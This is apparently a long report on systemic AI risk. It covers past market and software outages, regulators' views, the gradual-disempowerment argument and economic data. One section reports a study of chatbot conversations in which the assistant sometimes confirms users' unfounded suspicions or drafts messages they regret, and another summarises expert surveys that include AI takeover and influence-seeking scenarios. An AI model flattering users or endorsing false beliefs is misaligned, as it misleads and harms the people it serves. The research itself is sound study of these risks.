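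Researchers still disagree about what caused the Flash Crash. The data company Nanex argues that the large seller never placed orders designed to execute immediately, which would make its program a less likely cause. *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, by Menkveld and Yueshen, offers suggestive evidence that the crash got worse when traders stopped keeping prices in line across markets. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the stocks whose prices first diverged between trading venues were also the first to crash. If this explanation is right, links between markets can spread trouble but can also protect markets by bringing in buyers from elsewhere.

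In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule that made brokers control the risks of the orders they send to exchanges. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* describes a further proposal to block trades in a stock outside a moving band of prices. US markets later adopted this proposal.

### Knight Capital in 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about 10 percent of trading in US-listed shares, broke the new rule after it took effect. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what happened on August 1, 2012.

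Knight's order router divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a feature called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and nobody tested the feature again. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on the router's servers but missed one of the eight. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. When the market opened on August 1, seven servers worked correctly, but the switch turned on Power Peg on the eighth, which kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled.

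In 45 minutes, the router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Staff tried to fix it while it was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well. Knight eventually lost over $460 million.

The firm had missed several chances to prevent this. Its computers sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit. Knight ended up with positions worth about $6.65 billion, so at the average pace the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. The limit couldn't stop the router, and Knight relied instead on employees watching a screen that didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

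Knight's compliance reviewers had concluded that the firm met the SEC's rule. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that those worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data by mistake. Knight fixed that problem but didn't look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

Knight bore most of the losses, but its trades moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10 percent, so other investors got better or worse prices than they should have. Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown* says that a group of investors saved Knight from bankruptcy and that it later merged with the trading firm Getco. In its settlement with the SEC, Knight agreed to have an independent consultant review its software and risk controls.

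### CrowdStrike in 2024

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike, which sells security software to companies around the world, updated its Windows version, and the update made computers crash and restart repeatedly. Microsoft estimated that this affected about 8.5 million devices, under 1 percent of all Windows machines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The crashes still disrupted hospitals and airlines. Delta Air Lines put its losses at $500 million, according to This Week Health's *CrowdStrike Reveals Root Cause of Global System Outages*.

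Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that CrowdStrike had relied on tests from March of that year and withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but those that kept restarting couldn't reliably download a correction, so staff had to fix many of them by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) says that about 99 percent of its Windows installations were online again by July 29. The company has since increased its testing, added checks on new updates and brought in outside reviewers for its code.

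Testing every update for longer would also be risky, because customers would remain exposed to new attacks in the meantime. AI may make this choice harder. *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI*, by Milliken and Seers, reports that the Bank warned in July 2026 that better AI would probably require financial firms to update their software more often, and that the updates themselves could cause disruption.

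### What financial authorities say about AI

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for threats to the British financial system as a whole. It monitors the use of AI in banks' and insurers' core decisions and in financial markets, reliance on AI suppliers, and cyberattacks. The *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* says there was little evidence that firms were using advanced AI in ways that would threaten the system. Firms had mostly kept it out of lending decisions and core trading, partly because they found it too hard to interpret and predict. The committee expected the risk to grow, potentially quickly.

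Its concern about AI agents is partly about incentives, since a firm could benefit from using them even when that is bad for the system. A bank that lets agents make payments keeps the savings, but other people may bear some of the cost if fraud increases. Each trading firm might profit from using agents that together make markets more prone to sharp movements.

For years the Bank of England had insisted that existing rules were enough. Seers (2026) reports that this began to change in June, when Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden said the rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She also thought it unrealistic to involve a person in every action an agent takes. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that the Bank has raised the need for kill switches to protect markets.

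Members of Parliament had recommended stress tests specifically for AI. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, agreed that such tests would be valuable and described several projects under way:

- The Bank was studying possible economic and market effects of AI so that its wider stress tests would cover them.
- It was adding AI scenarios to tests of how financial firms cope with cyberattacks and other disruptions.
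- With authorities abroad, it was working on simulations to find out when AI trading agents would all move in the same direction and make a market fall worse.
- With another British regulator, it was preparing to repeat a survey of how financial firms use AI, which it runs every two years.

The simulations examine what happens under stress, which the laboratory markets with pricing agents did not. A survey every two years may be too slow for a technology that could spread within months, though the Bank also holds regular discussions with firms.

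Other countries face the same problem. The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial regulators across the G20 countries. In 2024 it published a report on AI's implications for financial stability, and in 2025 it published one on how to monitor AI adoption. Breeden says the Board's priorities for 2026 include sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI.

Britain can also oversee the suppliers themselves. The Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system, but had designated none by April 2026. Bruce (2026), in *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, quotes a complaint from Parliament that the powers were "sitting unused". A minister replied that the first decisions would come that year.

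In November the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) cited recent outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft as examples of how trouble at one provider can affect many firms at once, and said AI was deepening such dependencies and creating new ones. An outage is different from many firms acting on the same wrong answer from a model. But both companies also host AI models, so a bank that buys a second model as a backup might find that it runs in the same data centers as the first.

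The Bank's examples of similar trading behavior in 2026 didn't depend on AI either. In South Korea, funds that use borrowed money to multiply the market's daily movements made share prices fall further. For example, a fund that promises twice the market's daily return might hold $200 of shares with $100 of investors' money. If shares fall 10 percent, the fund loses $20, which leaves $80 of investors' money and $180 of shares, so it must sell $20 of shares to get back to two to one. Every such fund has to sell on the same day for the same reason. More intelligent software wouldn't necessarily change that, because the funds have to sell to keep their promise to investors.

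### The separate risk from AI debt

The Bank also warned in November that companies' borrowing to pay for AI was growing rapidly and was too opaque. The largest cloud companies alone were set to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, about 8 percent of the world total for borrowers with good credit ratings.

Losses on AI investments are a different danger from AI systems failing together, and the Bank treats the two risks separately. Lenders could lose their money even if every AI system worked perfectly, because data centers earned less than expected. A faulty model could disable banks even in an economy with no AI debt. One problem could lead to the other if a bankrupt AI company stopped serving its customers, but a fall in AI share prices is not evidence that AI systems will fail together.

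### Do circuit breakers and backups work?

The record of recovery is encouraging. In 2010 a five-second pause was enough to steady the E-mini, and investors who still had a good idea of what companies were worth soon started buying again. In 2022 British pension strategies that relied on borrowed money were caught in a spiral of falling government bond prices and forced sales. Regulators then required larger reserves, and those strategies held up when bond prices fell sharply in March 2026. The Bank of England again found limited damage to other markets during the market falls later that year.

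But circuit breakers have limits. The 2010 pause didn't cover individual shares, which is one reason they kept falling. During another period of market turmoil, on August 24, 2015, trading paused more than four times in each of 50 exchange-traded funds and 11 times in one, according to an analysis published by the SEC. Repeated pauses may give investors time to think, but they can also leave them unable to tell what a fund is worth.

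Pausing also works best where stopping does little harm. A five-second halt in share trading does investors little harm, but a patient on a ventilator can't wait for a software company to finish its investigation. A kill switch for payment agents would prevent wrong payments, but it would also block wages and rent unless people or simpler software could take over.

Backups can fail too if they share the original fault. Knight's staff removed the new code and went back to an older version, which is a standard way to recover from a bad update, but the older version contained the problem. A company that keeps last year's AI model in reserve could make the same mistake if both models learned the same fault from the same data.

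### What would turn a disruption into a catastrophe

Sienicki and Sienicki set out the steps that would have to follow an initial AI failure. It would have to do serious damage, spread widely and defeat attempts to intervene. The result would have to be a catastrophe on the scale of civilization, and people would then have to fail to recover from it. The three cases got no further than the early steps, and each recovery depended on something that had stayed intact:

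| Case | What made recovery possible | What could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | Buyers could still judge what shares were worth | Most buyers relying on models that misjudged prices in the same way |
| Knight Capital | Most of the losses fell on one firm, and other investors had the money to rescue it | Most brokers using the same faulty router |
| CrowdStrike | Over 99 percent of Windows computers were unaffected, and people could repair the rest | A fault in most computers, including those the repairers needed |

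The scale of a failure also affects how long repairs take. CrowdStrike's customers needed about ten days to bring nearly all their machines back. If the update had crashed half of all Windows computers, there would have been more than 50 times as many to repair, and the same number of people working at the same pace would have needed well over a year. This overstates the delay, because many more organizations would have sent their own staff to help. But those staff would have needed electricity, phones and instructions, and a wide enough failure could disrupt all three.

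A catastrophe would therefore require much wider dependence than any of these cases involved. The same AI systems, or systems with the same fault, would have to run many essential services, such as power, water, food distribution and payments. It would also require that people had lost the skill or equipment to run these services by hand, that the backups failed at the same time, and that repairs took longer than supplies of food, fuel and medicine lasted.

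Even a disaster that met all these conditions might not be permanent. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, recovery wouldn't have to restore today's institutions or technology. A shared failure seems more likely to cause permanent harm if it sets off another disaster, such as a nuclear war, or strikes a society that other shocks have already weakened, as in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis.

Past recoveries show that failures involving millions of trades or computers can still leave enough people and equipment unharmed to repair the damage. They can't rule out an unrecoverable failure, because if one had ended civilization, nobody would be studying it now. Organizations can partly test whether such repairs will remain possible as AI spreads. For example, a power company could run part of its grid without AI for a day and record which jobs its staff could no longer do.

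## What data from deployed AI show about work, culture and personal decisions

If people are already losing influence to AI, signs of it should appear in ordinary records such as chat logs, payrolls and music streaming data. These records cover far more people than any experiment or inquiry. But most exist for other purposes and none measures influence directly, so a figure can often have several explanations.

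### Personal decisions in 1.5 million chats

*Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues, covers 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025. Two of the researchers were at Anthropic when they wrote it, and the other two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could distort how someone thinks or acts:

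- *Beliefs.* The assistant confirms something false or unfounded, such as a user's suspicion that relatives and the police are jointly stalking her.
- *Value judgments.* The user asks for moral verdicts, for instance on whether a partner is a bad person, and accepts them.
- *Actions.* The user hands over a personal decision, or has the assistant write a breakup message and sends it unchanged.

A chat log rarely reveals what a user really values, so the researchers mostly measured *potential*, or whether a conversation could have had such an effect, even if it didn't. They compare this to a visit to the doctor, where the patient's dependence on the doctor's knowledge could lead to harm even if none occurs.

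A small AI model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of those given by people. That is a loose standard, because a model that rated every moderate case as severe would still meet it. Large differences between the rates are therefore more reliable than the exact figures.

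| What the ratings showed | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% for each |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs that a user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis | About 0.3% |

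These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The rates also varied widely by topic. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development, which made up around 40 percent of the total.

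Claude rarely made up falsehoods in the conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs. More often it agreed emphatically with what the user already suspected, and the user came back with a bigger claim. In other conversations, users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think they probably missed many such cases, since someone who regrets taking advice may never return to the chatbot to say so.

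### More flagged conversations, and users who liked them

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend instead in more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. Signs of actual distortion also rose that summer but fell by the end of the period.

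Part of the increase came from a shift toward personal topics, but the share also rose within those topics. The release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about that time may have contributed. Users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or the sample of rated conversations may have changed. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 ratings are for emotional conversations and the rest are for practical tasks. If Claude gets better at the tasks and half as many people rate them, the emotional share rises from 5 to 9.5 percent, even though nobody is using Claude differently.

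Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with potential for each of the three distortions. Their ratings were also unusually positive when they appeared to have come to believe something false, presumably because they still believed it. Their ratings were much less positive when they showed signs of having acted against their own values, since those signs often included regret.

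This matters because companies have long used people's ratings to train a *preference model*, which scores an assistant's responses during training. If people reward flattery, the assistant may learn to flatter. To test one of Anthropic's preference models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 requests that might lead an assistant to disempower the user, and kept the 360 most likely to do so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of these 32 times. The researchers then used the preference model to select the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets. The share of disempowering answers among those selected hardly changed as the sets grew, whereas it should have risen if the model rewarded such answers. On these requests, the preference model therefore pushed Claude neither toward disempowering answers nor away from them.

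### Why risky chats are a poor measure of society's influence

Sharma and colleagues say that gradual disempowerment, the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, could occur with or without widespread distortion of the kind measured in their own study. In one country, every chatbot could be honest and help people reach their own conclusions, while AI did nearly all the work and the government lived on taxes from data centers. Conversations there would score perfectly on Sharma's scale, but the people might still have little influence. In another country, flattering chatbots could mislead millions of users who still had jobs and votes that the government couldn't ignore.

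The study also examined each conversation separately, so it could not follow a person over several months or detect a shared influence on many people. If a chatbot gave ten million voters the same reasonable-sounding advice, each conversation might look harmless even if together they influenced an election. Losing a skill does not count as disempowerment in this framework unless the person needs it to understand the world or act on their values. By that standard, a driver who has GPS is no worse off for losing the ability to navigate by the stars, but a society that can't run its hospitals without AI might be worse off even if each doctor is satisfied with the help.

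One assumption in the argument about gradual disempowerment is that people will willingly give up decisions because doing so feels good at the time. The findings bear more directly on this assumption, and the approval ratings fit it. It would look weaker if rates were falling in random samples of other companies' chatbot users, or if people who had relied heavily on a chatbot tended to return to their own judgment. Sharma and colleagues recommend user interviews, studies of repeated conversations and randomized trials, which could show whether that happens.

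### American workers now get less than half of the country's income

Pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Gross domestic income counts everything earned from production in the country, including profits. The full year is expected to be the first since records began in 1929 in which workers received less than half of this income.

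According to the economic argument for gradual disempowerment, workers' share of income will undergo a lasting fall as AI replaces labor. A falling share may also be an earlier sign of this than falling wages. In Korinek and Suh's example, the share had already fallen to 84 percent when wages were near their peak.

The recent drop was fast. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the share was 58 percent in 1980 and 51.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025, a fall of 6.6 points in 45 years. It then fell another 1.8 points in one year.

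The economist Jared Bernstein, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, gives a simple formula for such changes:

change in labor share = growth in pay − inflation − growth in productivity

Over the year to September, pay and benefits in private industry rose 3.4 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Cost Index* (2026). Wages alone rose 3.1 percent but fell 0.6 percent after inflation, which implies inflation of about 3.7 percent. Productivity rose 2.1 percent, according to the bureau's separate release, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The formula then gives 3.4 − 3.7 − 2.1 = −2.4 percent, which would take the share from 51.4 to about 50.2 percent. This drop is roughly two-thirds of the actual fall, and a closer match is unlikely because the figures cover different parts of the economy.

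AI may not be the cause of any of this. Prices rose faster than wages, which Bernstein attributes to a war, and productivity growth of 2.1 percent is unremarkable. Still, he considers it unusual for workers' share to fall while unemployment is low, since workers can normally bargain for more when employers are short of staff.

### Several labor shares for the same quarter

Economists define the labor share in different ways, and news reports often don't mention which definition they are using. DiSalvo and York, in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, an analysis for the Tax Foundation, calculate two versions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* uses a third, and the news site Common Dreams reports a fourth. All of these figures are for the second quarter of 2026:

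| Definition | Workers' share |
|---|---|
| Pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income | 50.4% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics measure, for businesses outside farming | 52.8% |
| Pay as a share of national income | 54.7% |
| Pay and benefits as a share of private income after depreciation and taxes | 68.3% |

On a single definition, the drop over three months was 0.8 points. Comparing the Bureau's 52.8 percent with the 49.6 percent reported for the third quarter would give a drop of 3.2 points, because the two figures use different definitions. First estimates are also revised. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reported a record low of 54.1 percent for the first quarter on the Bureau's measure, which the Bureau later lowered to 53.7 percent, according to the Gulf Daily News.

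The long-run trend also depends on the definition. S&P Global (2026) reports that the share averaged 62.4 percent in the 1980s on the Bureau's measure and has averaged 55.5 percent since the start of 2020. DiSalvo and York find that workers' share, measured after depreciation and taxes, rose from about 69 percent in the late 1940s to 75 percent in the 1970s and has since fallen back to 68.3 percent.

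Depreciation, the cost of replacing worn-out buildings, machines and software, accounts for nearly 17% of gross income. It could make the effects of AI especially hard to detect. Servers lose their value within a few years, so a boom in data centers could lower workers' share of gross income even if AI replaced no workers. Subtracting depreciation from income before calculating workers' share would avoid this problem.

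### Other reasons for the decline

Much of the fall in labor's share of income happened before anyone could have used a language model at work. Haver Analytics estimates that labor's share of private business income, adjusted for taxes, fell from 69 to 61 percent between 2000 and 2022. Globalization and weaker unions are common explanations. Haver says the further decline many people expect from AI had not happened by early 2026.

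Taxes explain another part of the decline. Bernstein cites research by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick on business owners, such as doctors and consultants, who changed the legal form of their companies and now report as profit what used to count as pay. Zidar and Zwick attribute about a third of the decline in the corporate labor share to this change, which relabeled income without affecting who did the work.

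Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, argues that shareholders did not receive all the income that workers missed out on. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries grew by 68 percent and after-tax company profits by 113 percent, but dividends and interest paid to individuals grew by only 52 percent because companies kept much of the money to invest. This argument is weaker than it looks because retained profits still belong to the shareholders and usually make their shares more valuable, and some companies will spend the money on automation.

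A breakdown by industry could separate AI from most of these causes. If AI were driving the decline, workers' share should fall first and fastest in industries that can give it a lot of work, such as software and finance, and later or less in construction. The Star-Telegram quotes an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York as saying the share seems to be falling "across all industries". That pattern fits a broad cause such as inflation or employers' bargaining power, though it doesn't rule out a growing contribution from AI.

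A long fall in labor's share of income doesn't necessarily mean that people lose influence. In Britain between about 1790 and 1830, output per worker grew rapidly while real wages stagnated, so workers' share shrank. But factories needed workers, who later gained the vote and formed powerful unions. An AI economy would differ because employers would no longer need people, and the labor share alone can't show whether that has happened.

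A government's own dependence on workers is easier to calculate. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula for the most that taxes on labor could raise as a share of the economy:

maximum labor tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5 and labor gets half of all income, the maximum is 40 percent of GDP. If labor gets a fifth, it is about 18 percent, and if labor gets a twentieth, about 5 percent. All American taxes together are less than 30 percent of GDP. A fall of a few points in the labor share therefore leaves the government almost as dependent on its workers as before, and only a far larger fall could create something like an oil state.

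### Layoffs, jobs and productivity

American employers announced 617,189 job cuts in the first ten months of 2026 and attributed 121,401 of them to AI, according to the Taiwanese news site Yam News (2026). They had attributed 54,836 to AI in all of 2025. But the cuts attributed to AI fell to 1,265 in October, the lowest monthly figure of the year, after averaging more than 13,000 a month from January to September.

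These figures are based on what employers say, and an executive may blame AI for cuts caused by weak sales because it makes the company sound modern. The count also misses jobs that disappear without an announcement, for instance when a company doesn't replace people who leave. The 121,401 jobs counted are less than 0.1 percent of the roughly 160 million on company and government payrolls.

AI is also creating work. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reported in December that Goldman Sachs estimates construction employment linked to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend. That exceeds the bank's count of 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI since May 2023. But the construction jobs may last only as long as the building boom, and few laid-off designers will move into them.

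HRD America reported that unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, although payrolls had fallen by 6,000 from the month before. Fortune (2026) described a similarly mixed economy in September, with booming investment and weak hiring. The investment boom is weak evidence on whether AI is doing people's jobs. Much of the money is spent on imported servers, which are counted as investment but subtracted as imports, so their net contribution to GDP is zero.

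Productivity is a better test, because if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, companies should be producing much more per hour of human work. So far, there is no sign of such a surge. Output per hour was 2.9 percent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, but the increase in the third quarter was only 2.1 percent.

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November that there had been "relatively little displacement of workers by AI" so far. The news agency IANS (2026) reports that he also saw significant evidence of AI making some workers more productive, and of new occupations. But Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that he saw signs of AI substituting for labor in some sectors, especially for younger and less experienced workers.

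Young workers are a good group to watch because a company can stop hiring beginners long before it dismisses experienced staff. Showing that AI caused a drop in hiring is harder, because high interest rates, outsourcing and earlier overhiring can all reduce hiring in the same occupations, such as programming. A convincing study would compare beginners with experienced workers in the same occupation, and with beginners in jobs that AI can't yet do, preferably within the same companies. If employment fell only among beginners in jobs that AI can do, a general slowdown would be an unlikely explanation.

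The national figures fit the early stages of the economic argument but don't confirm it. A rising labor share as companies used more AI would count against it, but a few years of steady employment would not, because wages and jobs can hold up until machines take over the last important tasks.

Data on wealth ownership also suggest who would receive the income if labor lost its value. Yam News reports that the richest tenth of American households own nearly three-quarters of the country's wealth, while the poorer half own 2 percent. This supports the less reassuring part of Davidson's position, that humans as a whole could keep the wealth while most individuals had hardly any.

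### Half the uploads and a sliver of the listening

AI's share of new cultural work can be very different from its share of what people choose. The streaming service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. These tracks made up more than half of all uploads on peak days, but they accounted for only 1 to 3 percent of streams.

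Deezer found that up to 85 percent of streams of AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, which usually means that someone programmed computers to play the tracks so they could collect the royalties. If 85 percent were still fraudulent, genuine streams of AI-generated tracks would make up between 0.15 and 0.45 percent of all streams on the service.

If AI could take over culture, as some argue, machine-made work should attract audiences as well as fill catalogs. In music, it has mostly just filled catalogs. But the streaming service Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, which partly explains their small audience there. A service that wanted to save on royalties might recommend them. Comparing a day's uploads with a day's listening is also unfair, because people play many songs written before AI could compete. AI's share of listening to new music would be a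 better measure, ideally with data from several services with different policies.

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes an index of human influence over culture. One part is the share of widely consumed works that people made, weighted by how much attention each work gets. By that measure, music on Deezer is still at least 97 percent human-made. The other parts would cover who decides what gets distributed, how much people interact with each other instead of with AI, and how varied AI-made culture is.

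The second part might already be lower than the first. For example, someone who lets software choose every song may hear only human musicians, even though no person chose the music. An average of all four parts could hide this, but Sahoo would have regulators step in if any one part fell too far within a year. The index is still a proposal, and nobody has yet applied it to data.

Sahoo also argues that cultural disempowerment is hard to notice, because culture shapes the preferences people would use to judge it. If that were entirely true, the claim would be very hard to test. Complaints about AI music would show that people still notice, but a lack of complaints could mean either that people are content or that the culture has already changed their preferences. Figures on attention at least don't depend on how people feel about the change.

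Comparable data on text are scarcer. The operators of a large server where scientists post papers before peer review said that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, and in October 2026 they limited each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap response to AI. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month, as Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*. This suggests that AI is increasing the supply of scientific writing. It doesn't show whether anyone reads the additional papers or how much of the work in them AI did, since a researcher may do the thinking and use a chatbot only for the prose.

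Some researchers look for sudden increases in phrases that chatbots favor. Sharma and colleagues cite one such analysis, which suggests that British members of Parliament use ChatGPT to write speeches. Such methods can show that a habit is spreading, but people also pick up phrases from each other, and a politician may agree with every word of a speech that software drafted. To find evidence of lost influence, researchers would have to know whether the software changed what the politician argued for. The WildChat study of narrowing ideas came closer to testing this, with mixed results.

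### Letting agents shop, write and do research

Unlike chatbots, personal agents can act without asking the user about every step. OpenAI introduced its agents, called Dots, in September 2026 and on December 2 opened them to people who pay $20 a month. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* says that they can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user has connected. Meta has a rival agent called Muse. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half.

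That is fast, but it amounts to less than 3 percent of the two countries' population, and setting up an account doesn't mean handing over decisions. One user might have an agent reorder the same detergent every month, while another might let it choose her insurance and reply to her friends. Researchers could tell these cases apart only if the companies published how much money agents spend, how often users approve a purchase beforehand and how often they reverse one.

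If the disempowerment argument is right, people should approve fewer actions individually over time and let agents take more important actions on their own. It would be evidence against the argument if users kept rejecting a steady share of their agents' choices or withdrew permissions after a mistake. Agents could also affect markets by sharing the same habits. In the Magentic Marketplace simulation, most agents strongly favored the first offer they received. If millions of real agents did the same, they could change how businesses compete, even though each customer could still overrule their own agent.

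AI companies have delegated more work to AI than most companies have. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without any help in October, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing code that serves models to users.

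The success rate covers only tasks that researchers chose to give agents, which makes the trend harder to interpret. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder work, and the rate would then understate their progress. Researchers may also learn which tasks agents do well and stop assigning the others, which would raise the rate even if the agents stayed the same. OpenAI could check whether agents are improving by giving them the same set of tasks every few months.

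The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI evidently still finds its researchers worth employing, so for now the AI looks more like an assistant than a replacement.

Completing tasks is also different from deciding which tasks are worth doing. A laboratory could automate every two-to-four-hour job and stay under human control if its researchers still chose the questions, understood the results and could stop a project. Researchers could also lose control when agents succeed at far fewer tasks, if they approved plans they no longer had time to read. OpenAI could measure how much control its staff keep by recording who proposed each research project, how often staff rejected an agent's proposal, and whether they could explain their reasons without asking another agent.

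## What experts expect and where research effort goes

Researchers mostly have to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by asking people, because none has ever happened. Many surveys collect a single overall probability, which can't show whether respondents fear a takeover, a war or a slow loss of human influence.

### Dividing the risk among scenarios

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked for a breakdown in August 2020 and published the results the next year. They wrote to 135 researchers, mostly at leading AI safety and governance organizations, and 75 replied. Each respondent had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then divide the probability among six options:

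- one hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world
- several AIs, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically
- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some influence
- AI makes a war between humans much worse
- someone deliberately misuses AI
- something else happens

The second and third options come from the two halves of Christiano's 2019 essay. The median answer was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each of the five named scenarios and 20 percent for "something else".

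Individual respondents disagreed sharply, even though the medians were split nearly evenly. Nearly two-thirds gave 10 percent or less to at least three options, and every option received 70 percent or more from at least one respondent. The median for the first three scenarios combined was 50 percent, although their separate medians add up to at most 37.5 percent. This can happen when people favor different scenarios. For example, if three researchers divide 50 percent among those scenarios as 40-5-5, 5-40-5 and 5-5-40, the median for each scenario is only 5 percent.

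The respondents had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6. Most of the "other" scenarios they described had no public write-up at the time, so the list of scenarios was clearly incomplete. The answers are also shares of the total risk, not probabilities. A researcher who gives a scenario 10 percent of the total would put its probability at 0.2 percent if she thinks the risk of any AI catastrophe is 2 percent, but at 5 percent if she thinks that risk is 50 percent.

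### A comparison of 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about a longer list of risks, in three rounds from September to November 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

For each risk they knew about, experts distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once for a future with no new safeguards and once for a future in which companies and governments make "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risk. These were the average probabilities of a catastrophic outcome:

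| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics, such as an AI race | 16.6% | 7% |

Experts therefore rated power centralization about as dangerous as the risks that developers already watch most closely. The ranking in the table is uncertain because the 95 percent interval for power centralization runs from 12 to 25 percent and overlaps the intervals for the other risks.

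The list doesn't include gradual disempowerment. The nearest category is loss of human agency, and risks from groups of AI agents have their own category. With pragmatic safeguards, only five of the 24 risks stayed above 10 percent, and these two categories were not among the five. No risk fell below 5 percent, so both are between 5 and 10 percent.

Experts gave each of 18 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody adds safeguards. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these estimates as if the risks were independent, which would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 85 percent or more (1 − 0.9^18). They say the outcomes are probably correlated, and nobody asked the experts for a combined figure. For example, one cyberattack by a runaway AI could count under several of the risks.

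### How the question shapes the answer

"Catastrophic" in this study means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths have produced probabilities of only 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. Saeri and colleagues also rate "authoritarian lock-in" as equivalent to a million deaths, but acknowledge that it may belong nearer to 100 million.

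The five-year limit makes slow pathways look less serious. An expert who was sure that people would lose most of their influence by 2050 could still rate the harm by 2030 as minor. Saeri and colleagues add that an attack crossing the threshold may be easier to imagine than a gradual social change doing so.

The broad definitions also make the ratings harder to interpret. Power centralization includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert who rated it highly could have been worried about a dictator or about ordinary inequality. The definition of lost agency includes people feeling disempowered or becoming "cognitively enfeebled", which is closer to overusing a chatbot than to living under a government that no longer needs its citizens.

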